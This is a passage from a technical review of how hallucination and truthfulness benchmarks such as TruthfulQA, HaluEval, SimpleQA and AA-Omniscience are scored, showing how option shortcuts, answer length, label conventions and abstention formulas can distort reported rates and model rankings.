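The figure of 200 has two other limits. First, Bang and colleagues let the model write at length, while the original task asks for one or two sentences. A longer answer can explain that a stereotype is false, but it can also add new false claims. Second, the researchers looked only at the questions that MC1 counted as wrong. They didn't count the questions that the model passed on MC1 but answered falsely in writing, so the analysis can't show how far the two kinds of error offset each other in the average.

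### Right options without the question

When the prompt shows all the options, a model can also get credit for test-taking skill. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) traces this concern to a case study by Turner and Kurzeja, who showed that simple rules can answer many TruthfulQA items without using the question.

One rule is to eliminate options that imply each other. A question about the meaning of the song "Puff the Magic Dragon" has one option about smoking weed and another about smoking marijuana. Only one option can be correct, so both of these must be wrong. A second rule is to pick the odd one out. Three of the four options are about drugs, so the odd one out is the loss of innocence in children.

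On 256 questions from MC1, random guessing would score 22.4%. A decision tree combining the two rules would score 79.6% if it applied them perfectly, though a logical slip in the hand labelling may make this figure slightly too high. When Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro applied the rules without seeing the questions, the tree scored 66.6%. GPT-4, which did see the questions, scored about 60% when OpenAI released it.

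These figures show that the shortcuts exist, but not that models use them. Models can't use them under the original procedure, which scores each answer separately. TruthfulQA's creators released the two-option version in response in January 2025. They concluded that models tested without examples were probably not relying much on the shortcuts, because models scored very similarly on the old and new versions, but they recommended the new version in case future models did. The conclusion is reasonable, but similar scores are limited evidence for it, because the ranking would also stay the same if every model relied on the shortcuts to about the same degree.

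The two-option version removes the paraphrases, but its true and false answers still differ in ways unrelated to the question. Chandak and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on half of the items, showing it only the options. On the other half, it picked the true answer 83% of the time, where chance is 50%. The same procedure got 41% on MMLU-Pro, a ten-option exam benchmark where chance is 10%, and the model got 23% from the options alone without fine-tuning. Chandak and colleagues acknowledge that a model that sees the question need not use these differences between answers.

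The 83% therefore matters most for methods that train on TruthfulQA's answers. Li and colleagues trained simple classifiers on LLaMA-7B's internal activations to separate the benchmark's true answers from its false ones. The best classifier was 83.3% accurate on held-out question-answer pairs. They reported a 40-percentage-point gap between this kind of accuracy and that of the model's written answers, and interpreted it as a sign that the model "knows" more than it writes. Some of the gap could instead come from regularities in how the benchmark's creators worded true and false answers. Testing a classifier that sees only the answers would help separate the two explanations.

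Li and colleagues then used these classifiers to choose how to shift the model's activations while it wrote. On Alpaca, a version of LLaMA fine-tuned to follow instructions, this raised truthfulness from 32.5% to 65.1%. That result is stronger evidence than classifier accuracy because the model wrote its own answers instead of choosing from a list.

### Option letters and written text

Many tests that display the options score the model on the probabilities of the first token after the prompt, without having it write a reply. The most likely of "A", "B", "C" and "D" counts as its choice. But a chat model may put most of the probability on openings such as "Sure" or "I'm sorry", leaving little for the letters. The most likely letter can then differ from the option the model would name in a written reply.

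*My Answer is C* (2024) found that first-token probabilities heavily misrepresent what instruction-tuned models write. They also varied more with the prompt's format than written answers did, and showed more selection bias, a preference for certain options regardless of their content. The paper considers using first-token probabilities especially doubtful on sensitive topics, where models often refuse to answer. *Look at the Text* (2024) found that written choices were more robust than first-token choices when the researchers altered the questions. The two were about equally robust for Mistral, the only model whose first-token choices matched its text.

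A TruthfulQA score based on letter probabilities can therefore be wrong in two ways. The model may name a different option from the one whose letter is most likely, and it may write a different answer from the one it named if the prompt has no options. These findings don't apply directly to the standard MC1 and MC2 scores, which use the likelihood of whole answers. *My Answer is C* calls for the same kind of comparison for whole-answer likelihoods.

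### Matching written answers to a reference

Chandak and colleagues made such a comparison in mathematics. They proposed answer matching, in which a model answers a question without seeing any options and a second model checks whether the answer is equivalent to a reference answer. This is easier than what many judge models do, because the second model doesn't have to work out the right answer itself.

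To compare scoring methods, they tested Qwen2.5-7B on the hardest questions in MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. Software can check the final answers there by fixed rules, which gives a reliable standard. They measured agreement with Scott's π:

π = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

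| How the answer gets its score | Agreement with rule-based grading (π) |
|---|---|
| Highest likelihood among the options, with only the question in the prompt | 0.07 |
| Choice from displayed options | 0.26 |
| Separate true/false verdict on each option | 0.43 |
| Written answer, graded by DeepSeek-V3 without a reference | 0.72 |
| Written answer, matched to a reference by a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 | 0.97 |
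| Written answer, matched to a reference by DeepSeek-V3 | 0.98 |

The true/false method shows why similar averages aren't enough. It estimated the model's accuracy at about 50%, close to the 52% from answer matching. But when both accuracies are near one half, chance agreement is also about 0.5, so a π of 0.43 means the method agreed with the correct grade on roughly 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.43, or 72%, of the questions. It misgraded more than a quarter of them, and its average was close because the errors in the two directions nearly cancelled, which might not happen with another model.

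The method with a π of 0.07 is the closest to MC1, but it probably does worse on MATH than it would on TruthfulQA, where most questions need no calculation. Qwen2.5-7B can work through a hard problem when it writes an answer, whereas likelihood scoring measures only how probable each final answer is without the working. The result still shows that likelihood scores can be almost unrelated to written performance on some tasks, so agreement on one benchmark is poor evidence of agreement on another.

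Chandak and colleagues used MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions, to study questions with answers in ordinary language. People graded 800 written responses from four leading models, taking more than a minute per response on average. The analysis kept the 493 MMLU-Pro and 126 GPQA-Diamond questions that both annotators considered specific enough to have one correct answer. The best of the matching models agreed with a human grader about as well as a second human did. Multiple-choice results agreed with human grades much less, as did the grades from judge models without a reference answer. In more than 80% of its errors, the strongest of those judges accepted an answer that people had marked wrong.

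Changing the method also changed the models' rankings. Among the 17 models that Chandak and colleagues ranked, R1-Distill Llama 70B and Gemma-3 27B fell considerably in rank on MMLU-Pro when they had to write their answers, and WizardLM and Llama-4 Scout fell on GPQA-Diamond. Several of OpenAI's smaller chat models rose in rank. Scores on GPQA-Diamond dropped by more than 20 percentage points across models. Multiple-choice scores therefore overstated what the models could do, by amounts that varied between models.

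Answer matching has its own limits. Requiring a single correct answer removed more than half of the questions and shifted the mix towards science and engineering. Chandak and colleagues also didn't test whether a model could get undeserved credit by giving vague answers or several answers at once. TruthfulQA would be harder to grade this way than either exam, because many of its questions have several true answers and some of its reference answers are refusals. A matcher would need the full list of true answers and a rule for noncommittal replies.

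### The same models under both scores

The most direct evidence about TruthfulQA comes from Calvo Figueras, Sagarzazu and colleagues (2025), in *Truth Knows No Language*. They had the benchmark professionally translated into Spanish, Catalan, Galician and Basque, and tested 12 open models with both MC2 and a judge model. The judge was Google's Gemma 2 9B, fine-tuned on GPT-judge's training data and machine translations of it. For four of the models, people also rated written answers to the same 100 questions in each language.

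The judge's agreement with people, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.74 in English and between 0.60 and 0.75 in the other four languages. Like Scott's π, kappa corrects for chance agreement. MC2's agreement with people was much lower in all five languages.

Even so, MC2 ranked the models fairly well in English. Of the 15 pairs among the six instruction-tuned models, MC2 and the judge ordered only one differently, Llama-3-70B and Llama-3.1-70B, whose MC2 scores were 0.3 points apart. A team that only wanted to rank these six models could have used MC2 instead of the judge and gotten nearly the same order.

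MC2 was much less informative about the size of the differences. The instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-70B had MC2 scores within 0.1 points of each other, but their scores from the judge were 7 points apart. People rated 36% of answers from the base version of Llama-3-70B as truthful and 67% from the instruction-tuned version, while MC2 rose only from 44.6% to 58.7%.

It also missed most of the effect of language. These are the results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct:

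| Language | Truthful according to people | Truthful according to the judge | MC2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 67% | 66.2% | 52.7% |
| Spanish | 61% | 66.3% | 54.9% |
| Catalan | 63% | 65.5% | 55.2% |
| Galician | 51% | 57.9% | 54.8% |
| Basque | 34% | 47.4% | 49.1% |

From English to Galician, the share of answers that people rated truthful fell by 16 points, while MC2 rose by 2. From English to Basque, the share fell by 33 points and MC2 by less than 4. A developer who relied on MC2 would have concluded that the model was about as truthful in Galician as in English. The human ratings cover only 100 questions. The drop in Basque is too large to dismiss because of the small sample, but differences of a few points mean little. For instance, people rated the 8B and 70B instruction-tuned models equally truthful in English, whereas the larger model scored 6 points higher on MC2 and nearly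 10 points higher with the judge. The sample is too small to show that the automatic scores are wrong about that pair.

A written answer can be rated truthful without being informative. People rated the base version of Llama-3-70B truthful 36% of the time in English and 58% in Spanish, but its informativeness was 98% in English and 67% in Spanish. Calvo Figueras and colleagues explain that base models in Spanish, Catalan and Galician often gave replies such as "I have no comment", which count as truthful.

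### Methods that gain on one form only

Papers on reducing hallucination often report a single form, but the ones that report both show how much the choice can matter. Kai and colleagues give these scores for methods applied to LLaMA-7B:

| Method | MC1 | Truthful written answers | Truthful and informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.62% | 30.97% | 27.78% |
| Alpaca | 26.93% | 39.17% | 38.92% |
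| Inference-time intervention | 25.9% | 49.1% | 43.5% |
| Contrastive decoding | 24.4% | 55.3% | 44.4% |
| DoLa | 31.95% | 40.88% | 39.66% |
| SH2 | 27.91% | 64.99% | 41.49% |

Li and colleagues introduced inference-time intervention. Contrastive decoding favours tokens to which a larger model, here LLaMA-13B, assigns a higher probability than the smaller model does.

Every method improved on the unmodified model in all three columns, so MC1 correctly indicated the direction of change each time. But it was a poor predictor of which method was best. Contrastive decoding gained less than one point on MC1 but had the highest share of written answers that were both truthful and informative. DoLa had the highest MC1 but ranked fourth of the five methods on that share. Only two of the ten possible pairs of methods were in the same order on both measures.

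Some of this may come from differences between experiments, because Kai and colleagues copied the figures for inference-time intervention and contrastive decoding from other papers. Among the three methods they ran themselves, only DoLa and SH2 change order. DoLa scores 4 points higher than SH2 on MC1 but about 2 points lower on truthful and informative answers.

SH2's lead over DoLa is far larger on truthfulness alone, at 24 points. But 23.5% of SH2's answers were truthful and uninformative, compared with 3.2% of the unmodified model's. More than half of SH2's gain in truthfulness therefore came from uninformative answers. MC1 can't detect a change like this because it doesn't measure whether a model would have answered at all.

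In *TRACESTEER*, example answers raised MC1 on both diffusion models but did not improve the answers the models wrote. On LLaDA-8B-Instruct, the number of truthful written answers fell from 60 to 55 out of 122, and the share of informative ones fell from 82.0% to 79.5%. On Dream-7B-Instruct, truthfulness barely changed and informativeness fell from 70.5% to 59.8%. The examples may have matched the style of the stored answers without improving the models' own answers. A drop of five truthful answers could easily be chance, so the results don't show that examples make LLaDA less truthful, but they also don't support reading its MC1 gain as a reduction in hallucination.

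The paper's reported values for TRUE×INFO, its combined score for written answers, equal the average truthfulness multiplied by the average informativeness. This product generally differs from the share of answers that are both truthful and informative. For GPT-3 with the prompt that encouraged "I have no comment", multiplying Lin and colleagues' averages of 58.1% and 63.3% gives 36.8%, while the actual share was 21.4%. The product is too high when truthful answers are less likely than false ones to be informative.

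The method that *TRACESTEER* proposes improved MC1 on LLaDA much more than it improved written answers. MC1 rose by 26 questions, from 27 to 53, while truthful written answers rose by 10, from 60 to 70. Expressed as "hallucination rates", these gains are falls of 21 and 8 percentage points. The method trains on factual target answers, which may teach a model the usual wording of true answers as well as their content, and a likelihood score would reward both.

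## What yes/no labels measure

HaluEval's main score is label-only accuracy, the share of items on which the tested model's "Yes" (hallucinated) or "No" matches the stored label. The model only labels texts that it did not write, so unlike TruthfulQA's multiple-choice scores, this score does not depend on how likely the model is to write certain answers. If a paper reports one minus this accuracy as a hallucination rate, the number is the rate at which the model mislabels ready-made texts.

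### Where the false texts come from

*HaluEval* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) used ChatGPT to write the false texts. (This is a different team from the Li and colleagues who introduced inference-time intervention.) The team drew 10,000 items each from HotpotQA (questions and answers), OpenDialKG (conversations) and CNN/Daily Mail (news articles with summaries). For each question, they gave ChatGPT the right answer and background knowledge and told it to write a plausible false answer. ChatGPT wrote two, one after getting the instructions all at once and one after getting them in parts over a conversation. The team used the same method for the conversations and summaries.

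ChatGPT then chose which of the two false answers to keep. Its prompt contained an instruction to pick the correct answer and worked examples that each paired a right answer with a false one. Since both of the actual candidates were false, this meant picking the more convincing one. For a question about the political party of the man who opened the Royal Spa Centre in 1972, the right answer is "Conservative" and the stored false answer is "Labour Party".

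Li and colleagues describe no human check of these 30,000 texts and acknowledge that the texts still need quality control. Hong and colleagues, who use the question-answering task in their leaderboard, call its false answers human-annotated, but the annotators worked only on a separate set of ChatGPT responses.

Some of the "hallucinated" texts may be true, because one of the four recipes for a false answer is to make it too general or too specific. "A U.S. highway" would be too general an answer to a question about U.S. Highway 60, but it isn't false. Li and colleagues attribute 5,102 of the 10,000 false answers to this recipe. That count may be unreliable, because their figures for summaries list 3,106 missed texts from a recipe that supposedly produced only 2,614.

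The summarisation prompt has a similar problem. Its example of a hallucinated summary is meant to be factual but include something the document does not support. The example reports that a chameleon found in a Cardiff park had been put down after its owners abandoned and neglected it. The "right" summary mentions Cardiff Bay, but the document never mentions Cardiff, so by the same rule that summary should count as hallucinated too.

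For each item in HaluEval, software randomly picks either the true or the false text. The prompt describes the types of hallucination, gives labelled examples and requires a "Yes" or "No". It includes the source document for summaries but leaves out the background knowledge for questions, so the model has to rely on memory for those. When Li and colleagues added facts retrieved from Wikipedia, ChatGPT's accuracy on questions rose from 62.59% to 76.83%. Hong and colleagues, however, count the question-answering task as a test of faithfulness to given knowledge. Two papers can therefore report HaluEval accuracy on the same questions while one tests the model's recall and the other tests whether it can compare an answer with a passage.

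### The 19.5% figure

HaluEval also contains a production rate, the share of a model's own responses that contain hallucinations, which readers can easily confuse with the accuracy scores. Li and colleagues collected ChatGPT's responses to 5,000 user queries, and three people checked each response for unverifiable, false or irrelevant content. By majority vote, 977 responses (19.5%) contained a hallucination. The annotators agreed closely, with a Fleiss's kappa (another chance-corrected measure) of 0.81.

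The 19.5% rate is for instructions selected as likely to make ChatGPT hallucinate, not for ordinary queries. Li and colleagues started with about 52,000 instructions, sampled three responses to each and kept the 5,000 instructions whose responses differed most, because responses that disagree tend to contain more hallucinations. If the other 47,000 had produced no hallucinations, the rate over the whole set would have been about 1.9%. The true rate for the whole set is probably between 1.9% and 19.5%, assuming the selection worked as intended.

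Li and colleagues also used these 5,000 responses to test whether ChatGPT could recognize hallucinations, and its accuracy was 79.44%. Its error rate, 20.6%, is the share of responses that it labelled wrongly. This is close to 19.5%, the share of responses with a hallucination, only by coincidence.

### What accuracy hides

Let H be the share of false texts that a model labels "Yes" (hallucinated) and T the share of true texts that it labels "No". When half of the texts are false:

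accuracy = (H + T) / 2

A model that always says "No" has H = 0 and T = 1, so its accuracy is 50%. A model that always says "Yes", or says it at random to any fixed share of the texts, also gets 50%. One minus accuracy is the average of two error rates, one for missing false texts and one for rejecting true ones. Rejecting a true text isn't a hallucination under any of the definitions in use, but a paper that uses 100% minus accuracy as a hallucination rate counts it as one.

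Li and colleagues report how many false texts ChatGPT missed, so H and T can be estimated. The estimates below assume exactly 5,000 false and 5,000 true texts per task, though the random selection will have produced slightly different numbers.

| Task | Accuracy | False texts caught (H) | True texts accepted (T) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 62.6% | 38% | 87% |
| Dialogue | 72.4% | 82% | 63% |
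| Summarisation | 58.5% | 23% | 94% |

The accuracies differ by at most 14 points, but ChatGPT's behaviour differs far more between tasks. It accepted most of the false summaries, while in dialogue it caught most of the false responses but also rejected more than a third of the true ones. Someone using it to screen summaries would learn much more from the 23% than from the 58.5%.

On the 5,000 user queries the two kinds of text are not balanced, so the chance level changes. Always saying "No" would score 80.46% and always saying "Yes" would score 19.54%. Two versions of OpenAI's InstructGPT scored 80.42% and 80.40%, and Vicuna, a small open chat model, scored 19.48%. Each of these is within three items of a constant answer. The models probably gave almost the same label every time, and the 61-point gap between them would then reflect which label they preferred. None of the 11 models in the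 main comparison beat a constant "No". (A later table gives ChatGPT 86.22% on what seems to be the same test, which would beat it. Li and colleagues don't explain the difference.)

### Outputs that are neither yes nor no

Small models often ignore the instruction to answer "Yes" or "No". They may continue the question, write an explanation or say both words. If the scorer counts such outputs as wrong, then

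accuracy = v × a

where v is the share of outputs with a valid label and a is the accuracy on those outputs. With 75% valid labels and pure guessing, accuracy is 0.75 × 0.5, or 37.5%. If the scorer drops unreadable outputs instead, the same model gets 50%. It also gets 50% if the software treats every unreadable output as "No", provided that true and false texts are equally likely to produce one.

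Many methods change how well a model follows a format, which can distort comparisons when invalid labels count as wrong. If a method raised the share of valid labels from 75% to 95% while the model was still guessing, accuracy would rise from 37.5% to 47.5%. This would look like a 10-point reduction in hallucination, even though the model had become no better at recognising false text.

Li and colleagues don't say how they scored unreadable outputs, but their results suggest that they counted them as wrong. Alpaca scored 6.68% on questions, 17.55% on dialogue, 20.63% on summaries and 9.54% on user queries. Answering "Yes" or "No" to the user queries without regard to the text would score at least 19.5%, whatever the mix of answers. The most natural explanation for Alpaca's lower score is that some of its outputs were unreadable and counted as wrong. If Alpaca was guessing whenever it gave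 a valid label on questions, only about 13% of its outputs on them were valid.

EvalScope's documentation page *HaluEval* doesn't state a rule either. EvalScope tests the three 10,000-item tasks and leaves out the user queries. Besides accuracy, it reports precision (the share of "Yes" labels that are right), recall (which equals H), their harmonic mean F1, and the share of "Yes" answers, which shows whether a model always gives the same label.

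### Below chance with readable labels

A score below 50% can also come from a model that gives valid labels and gets most of them wrong. *The Truth Stays in the Family* (Choi, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports baseline accuracies of 27.65% to 38.89% on HaluEval's questions. Its method, TruthProbe, scores each attention head (a component that gathers information from earlier tokens) by how well a simple classifier can separate true from false answers using that head's output. It then strengthens the output of the high-scoring heads.

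They publish precision and recall as well as accuracy, so readers can work out how the models did on each kind of text. They don't specify which label counts as positive, so the table uses their term.

| Model | Accuracy | Right on positive texts | Right on other texts | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 38.9% | 9.4% | 68.3% | 13.4% |
| Vicuna-7B, its own head scores | 38.5% | 25.3% | 51.8% | 29.2% |
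| Vicuna-7B, LLaMA2-7B's head scores | 48.5% | 68.8% | 28.1% | 57.2% |
| Qwen2.5 | 27.7% | 42.0% | 13.3% | 36.7% |
| Qwen2.5, its own head scores | 35.0% | 56.6% | 13.5% | 46.5% |

The figures for "other texts" are calculated from accuracy and recall, assuming equal numbers of both kinds of text. Precision gives an independent estimate that agrees to within a fraction of a point, so almost none of the outputs for these texts can have been unreadable, unless the software had already turned unreadable outputs into labels. Qwen2.5 was apparently wrong in a consistent direction, and reversing all its labels would have given 72.4%. Unlike random guesses, its outputs carried information about which texts were true.

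The table also shows why F1 is a risky substitute for accuracy here. Vicuna's F1 more than doubled when it used its own head scores, which Choi and colleagues count as an improvement in judging truthfulness. But the model gained 16 points on positive texts and lost 16.5 on the others, so it mostly just gave the positive label more often. Using the head scores of LLaMA2-7B, the model Vicuna was built on, raised accuracy by nearly 10 points. Even then, a program that always gave the positive label would have done better on both measures, with an accuracy of 50% and an F1 of 66.7%. The result for Qwen2.5 is more encouraging because the model improved on positive texts without doing worse on the others.

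### Reversed labels and label probabilities

Papers also differ in what "Yes" means. In Li and colleagues' prompt, it means that the text contains a hallucination, but *Training-free Truthfulness Detection via Sparse MLP Value Vectors* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses it for texts that are not hallucinated.

Suppose a model says "Yes" to 80% of texts whatever they contain. If "Yes" means the text is false, as it originally did, the model flags 80% of false texts. If the meaning is reversed, it flags 20%. Accuracy is 50% either way on balanced items, but on the user queries it would rise from 32% to 68%. Precision, recall and F1 can change too, so a reader needs to know whether they were calculated for the false texts or the true ones before comparing them across papers.

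Liu and colleagues also choose a label without having the model write it. Their baseline appends "Yes" and "No" to the text in turn and picks the label with the higher log-likelihood. Their own method, TruthV, uses 30 labelled examples to choose certain units inside the model, then compares how strongly those units respond to each label. Both always produce a valid label, so neither is penalised for unreadable outputs. Llama-2-7B-Chat scored 43.99% on dialogue with written labels in Li and colleagues' test, and 49.38% with label likelihoods in Liu and colleagues' test. The prompts and samples also differ, so the missing penalty is only one possible reason for the gap. Neither score is evidence that the model can recognise a false response.

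### Length gives the answer away

A program can do well on HaluEval using only the length of each text. In a case study on the website TurnTrout, Turner and Kurzeja looked for the best rule of the form "call the text hallucinated if it is longer than a certain number of characters". They report scores of 93.3% for question answering (with a threshold of 27 characters), 82.6% for dialogue and 67.4% for summarisation. In Li and colleagues' tests, ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) scored 62.6%, 72.4% and 58.5% on the same tasks.

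The dialogue and summarisation figures may be in the wrong order. The listed thresholds are 284 characters for dialogue and 100 for summaries, and it would be odd for one-line replies to have a much higher threshold than summaries of news articles. Swapping the two columns wouldn't change the conclusion for summaries, because 67.4% and 82.6% are both higher than GPT-3.5's 58.5%. But length would then do worse than GPT-3.5 on dialogue, at 67.4% against 72.4%.

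The shortcut probably comes from how ChatGPT wrote the false texts. Right answers in HotpotQA are often just a name or a number, and the prompt let ChatGPT add about five words, which can triple the length of a two-word answer but makes little difference to a summary. The examples that Li and colleagues display don't show this difference in length, since "Conservative" and "Labour Party" both have 12 characters. The tested models could even pick up the shortcut from their prompt, where one example labels the short answer "U.S. Highway 60" as fine and the next labels a two-sentence answer about the lengths of two canals as hallucinated.

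GPT-3.5's low scores suggest that it made little use of length. Methods that learn from HaluEval's labels are more likely to rely on it. With 30 labelled examples, TruthV raised Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct from 53.27% to 93.89% on question answering, almost exactly what length alone achieves. On summaries the same model got only 59.10%. TruthV may have found units that respond to truth or to short answers. Testing it only on true and false answers of similar length, or reporting its accuracy on the items that the length rule gets wrong, would help decide between these explanations.

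Choi and colleagues' head scores have the same weakness, because they also come from classifiers trained on HaluEval's true and false answers. The accuracy of those classifiers could partly reflect the length of the answers.

Answer length can also push a score below chance. A model that preferred longer answers and labeled the short ones hallucinated would score about 6.7% on question answering. Alpaca scored 6.68%, but its score on user queries makes unreadable outputs the likelier cause. The question-answering accuracy alone can't distinguish the two explanations. A preference for longer answers might also explain some of Vicuna's and Qwen2.5's results in Choi and colleagues' tests.

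### Does recognising false text predict writing less of it?

Li and colleagues connect recognition with production through two examples in which ChatGPT corrected a written response after receiving retrieved facts. Using HaluEval accuracy as a hallucination rate requires a stronger connection. Models that are better at recognising false texts would have to write fewer of them, and methods that improve recognition would have to reduce how much models make up.

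A model's accuracy at recognizing false text is probably somewhat related to how often it writes false text, because a model that knows the answer to a question can use that knowledge both to judge an answer and to write one. But HaluEval's false texts are ones ChatGPT was instructed to write in 2023, and they may look nothing like another model's unintended mistakes. Two models with the same recognition accuracy can also produce very different amounts of false text if one tends to guess when unsure and the other tends to say that it doesn't know.

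Hong and colleagues tested 20 open models on 15 tasks, some that require a verdict on a text and others that require a written answer. They conclude that models are better at judging factuality and faithfulness than at producing factual and faithful text. Llama-2 models, for instance, did relatively well at checking claims and poorly at answering questions from memory. The conclusion may be right, but scores on the two kinds of task aren't directly comparable. Guessing gets about 50% on a balanced true/false task and almost nothing on a task that requires the exact answer, so higher scores on the verdict tasks don't by themselves show greater ability.

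Their measures of production are partly proxies too. For written summaries, the leaderboard uses ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with a reference summary. The chat version of Llama-2-7B has a slightly higher overall faithfulness score than the base model (38.69 versus 37.94). But it scores much lower on XSum, a set of one-sentence news summaries, when rated by FactKB, a model that rates factual accuracy (47.64 versus 80.75). So whether recognition tracks production can depend on how a team measures production.

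Choi and colleagues provide a closer comparison, though with images, by testing four models that accept both images and text on two benchmarks. POPE consists of yes/no questions about whether an object is in a picture. CHAIR counts the absent objects that a model mentions when describing a picture. The table gives each model's results before and after TruthProbe, which used head scores from the text-only model that the tested model was built on. The POPE figures are for images from the COCO collection, which also supplied the images for CHAIR.

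| Model | POPE accuracy | Captions with an absent object | Object mentions that are absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 86.9% → 86.7% | 23.0% → 17.4% | 7.0% → 5.4% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 87.7% → 88.3% | 13.4% → 11.2% | 6.9% → 4.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-Instruct | 87.6% → 88.1% | 13.2% → 12.2% | 6.1% → 5.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-Omni | 85.1% → 87.3% | 11.4% → 10.8% | 5.3% → 5.9% |

For LLaVA-NeXT and Qwen2.5-VL-Instruct, yes/no accuracy on POPE and caption accuracy both improved. LLaVA-1.5 had the largest drop in captions that mentioned an absent object, but its yes/no accuracy fell slightly. Qwen2.5-VL-Omni had by far the largest gain in yes/no accuracy, but a larger share of the objects it mentioned were false. A team that used POPE to decide where the method had reduced hallucination most would have picked Qwen2.5-VL-Omni, whereas a team that used the captions would have picked LLaVA-1.5.

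Yes/no accuracy also poorly predicted which unmodified models hallucinated less in captions. Qwen2.5-VL-Omni had the lowest accuracy but the fewest hallucinated objects on both caption measures. Four of the six pairs of models ranked in opposite orders on POPE and CHAIR.

The CHAIR test covered only 500 images, so the differences between the three best models' caption scores could be due to chance, and the rise for Qwen2.5-VL-Omni is small. Choi and colleagues also normalised the head scores differently for the two benchmarks, so the method was not quite the same in both tests. A model can also improve its CHAIR score by mentioning fewer objects.

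## How abstentions and denominators change the rate

Just as a model can improve its CHAIR score by mentioning fewer objects, it can make fewer false statements by answering fewer questions. Whether this lowers its hallucination rate depends on the formula. Suppose a model gets 50 of 100 questions right and 20 wrong, and declines the other 30. A paper could report its hallucination rate as 50% (one minus accuracy), 20% (wrong answers as a share of all questions), 29% (as a share of the questions it attempted) or 40% (as a share of the questions it didn't get right).

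The four formulas also respond differently when the model or the test changes:

| Change | Right / wrong / declined | One minus accuracy | Wrong ÷ all | Wrong ÷ attempted | Wrong ÷ not right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 / 20 / 30 | 50% | 20% | 29% | 40% |
| Model declines 10 questions it used to get wrong | 50 / 10 / 40 | 50% | 10% | 17% | 20% |
| Model declines 10 questions it used to get right | 40 / 20 / 40 | 60% | 20% | 33% | 33% |
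| Model gets 10 questions right that it used to decline | 60 / 20 / 20 | 40% | 20% | 25% | 50% |
| Test gains 100 easy questions, and the model gets them all right | 150 / 20 / 30 | 25% | 10% | 12% | 40% |

Replacing wrong answers with refusals improves every rate except one minus accuracy, which treats the two as equally bad. The rate in the last column improves from 40% to 33% when the model withholds answers it knows and worsens to 50% when the model learns new ones, although the number of false answers is 20 in both cases. It measures how often the model answers when it doesn't have the right answer, not how often a user would see a false one. Its advantage is that it doesn't depend on how many easy questions the test contains. The easy questions in the bottom row cut each of the other rates by half or more without any change in the model.

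If a model answers every question, the first three rates are equal and the last is 100%, even if it gets only one wrong. If a model declines every question, one minus accuracy is 100%, the rate over attempted questions is undefined, and the other two rates are 0%.

### Which benchmark uses which formula

In *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) introduced SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions with one answer each. They kept a question only if at least one of four responses from OpenAI models was wrong. A judge model compares each answer from a tested model with the reference answer and marks it correct, incorrect or not attempted.

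For SimpleQA, Wei and colleagues report the share of all questions that a model answers correctly and the share of attempted questions that it answers correctly, but they don't define a hallucination rate. Subtracting the second share from one gives the share of attempted questions that the model gets wrong. But when Kalai and colleagues discuss SimpleQA results, they use "rate of hallucination" for the share of all questions that the model gets wrong. "The hallucination rate on SimpleQA" can therefore mean either.

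The boundary between a wrong answer and an abstention also affects the rate. In one of Wei and colleagues' examples, the model names the wrong footballer and adds that it isn't totally sure. SimpleQA counts this as incorrect, but Norman and colleagues' definition of hallucination covers only statements without qualifying language.

PreciseWikiQA, the short-answer part of HalluLens, calculates its hallucination rate by dividing wrong answers by attempted questions. Bang and colleagues generate its 5,000 questions from Wikipedia, which they assume every tested model was trained on. They therefore also treat declining to answer as a failure, and report it separately as a "false refusal rate".

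AA-Omniscience, a benchmark from the testing company Artificial Analysis, uses wrong answers over everything not right. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, define the rate as:

hallucination rate = incorrect / (partially correct + incorrect + declined)

An answer is partially correct if it is accurate but not at the requested level of detail, such as "25" when the reference is 24.8. The prompt tells models to answer only if confident and says that declining is better than being wrong. The benchmark's main score, the Omniscience Index, is the percentage of all questions answered correctly minus the percentage answered wrongly. The starting results above give an index of 30. A model that declined every question would score 0, which would have placed it fourth among the 36 models in the original test. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge this limitation but note that the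 most cautious model still attempted 42% of the questions.

The denominator of the AA-Omniscience rate is easy to misread. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* describes the rate as incorrect answers divided by total answers, but gives Gemini 3 Pro Preview an accuracy of 54% and a rate of 88%, which add up to more than 100%. The official formula divides incorrect answers by all the questions the model did not answer correctly. The incorrect answers are then 88% of the remaining 46%, or about 40% of all questions, and subtracting that from 54% comes close to the index of 13 that the article reports.

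The choice of formula can reverse a ranking. These rates come from Wei and colleagues' 2024 results, recalculated from the shares of right, wrong and declined answers:

| Model | Declined | One minus accuracy | Wrong ÷ all | Wrong ÷ attempted | Wrong ÷ not right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 9.2% | 57.3% | 48.1% | 53.0% | 83.9% |
| GPT-4o | 1.0% | 61.8% | 60.8% | 61.4% | 98.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 35.0% | 71.1% | 36.1% | 55.5% | 50.8% |
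| Claude 3 Haiku | 75.3% | 94.9% | 19.6% | 79.4% | 20.7% |

Claude 3 Haiku has the lowest "hallucination rate" by two of the formulas and the highest by the other two.

Rates over attempted questions are also hard to compare because models attempt different questions. On PreciseWikiQA, Bang and colleagues report similar hallucination rates for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (48%) and GPT-4o (45%), but the Llama model declined 83% of the questions and GPT-4o only 4%. Of all the questions, the Llama model answered 8% wrongly and 9% correctly, compared with 43% and 53% for GPT-4o. If the Llama model attempted mostly easy questions, its 48% rate makes it look more reliable than it is. Comparing the two on the questions that both attempted would be fairer.

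### Why forced-choice proxies miss abstentions

TruthfulQA's likelihood scores depend only on how the probabilities of the listed answers compare with each other. Suppose a question has one true and one false answer, and the model gives them probabilities of 20% and 60%. MC1 is 0 and MC2 is 0.25. Training then teaches the model to decline when it is unsure, so it gives "I don't know" a probability of 90% and every other answer a tenth of what it had before. The model now usually declines instead of writing the false answer, but the listed answers have probabilities of 2% and 6%, so both scores stay the same.

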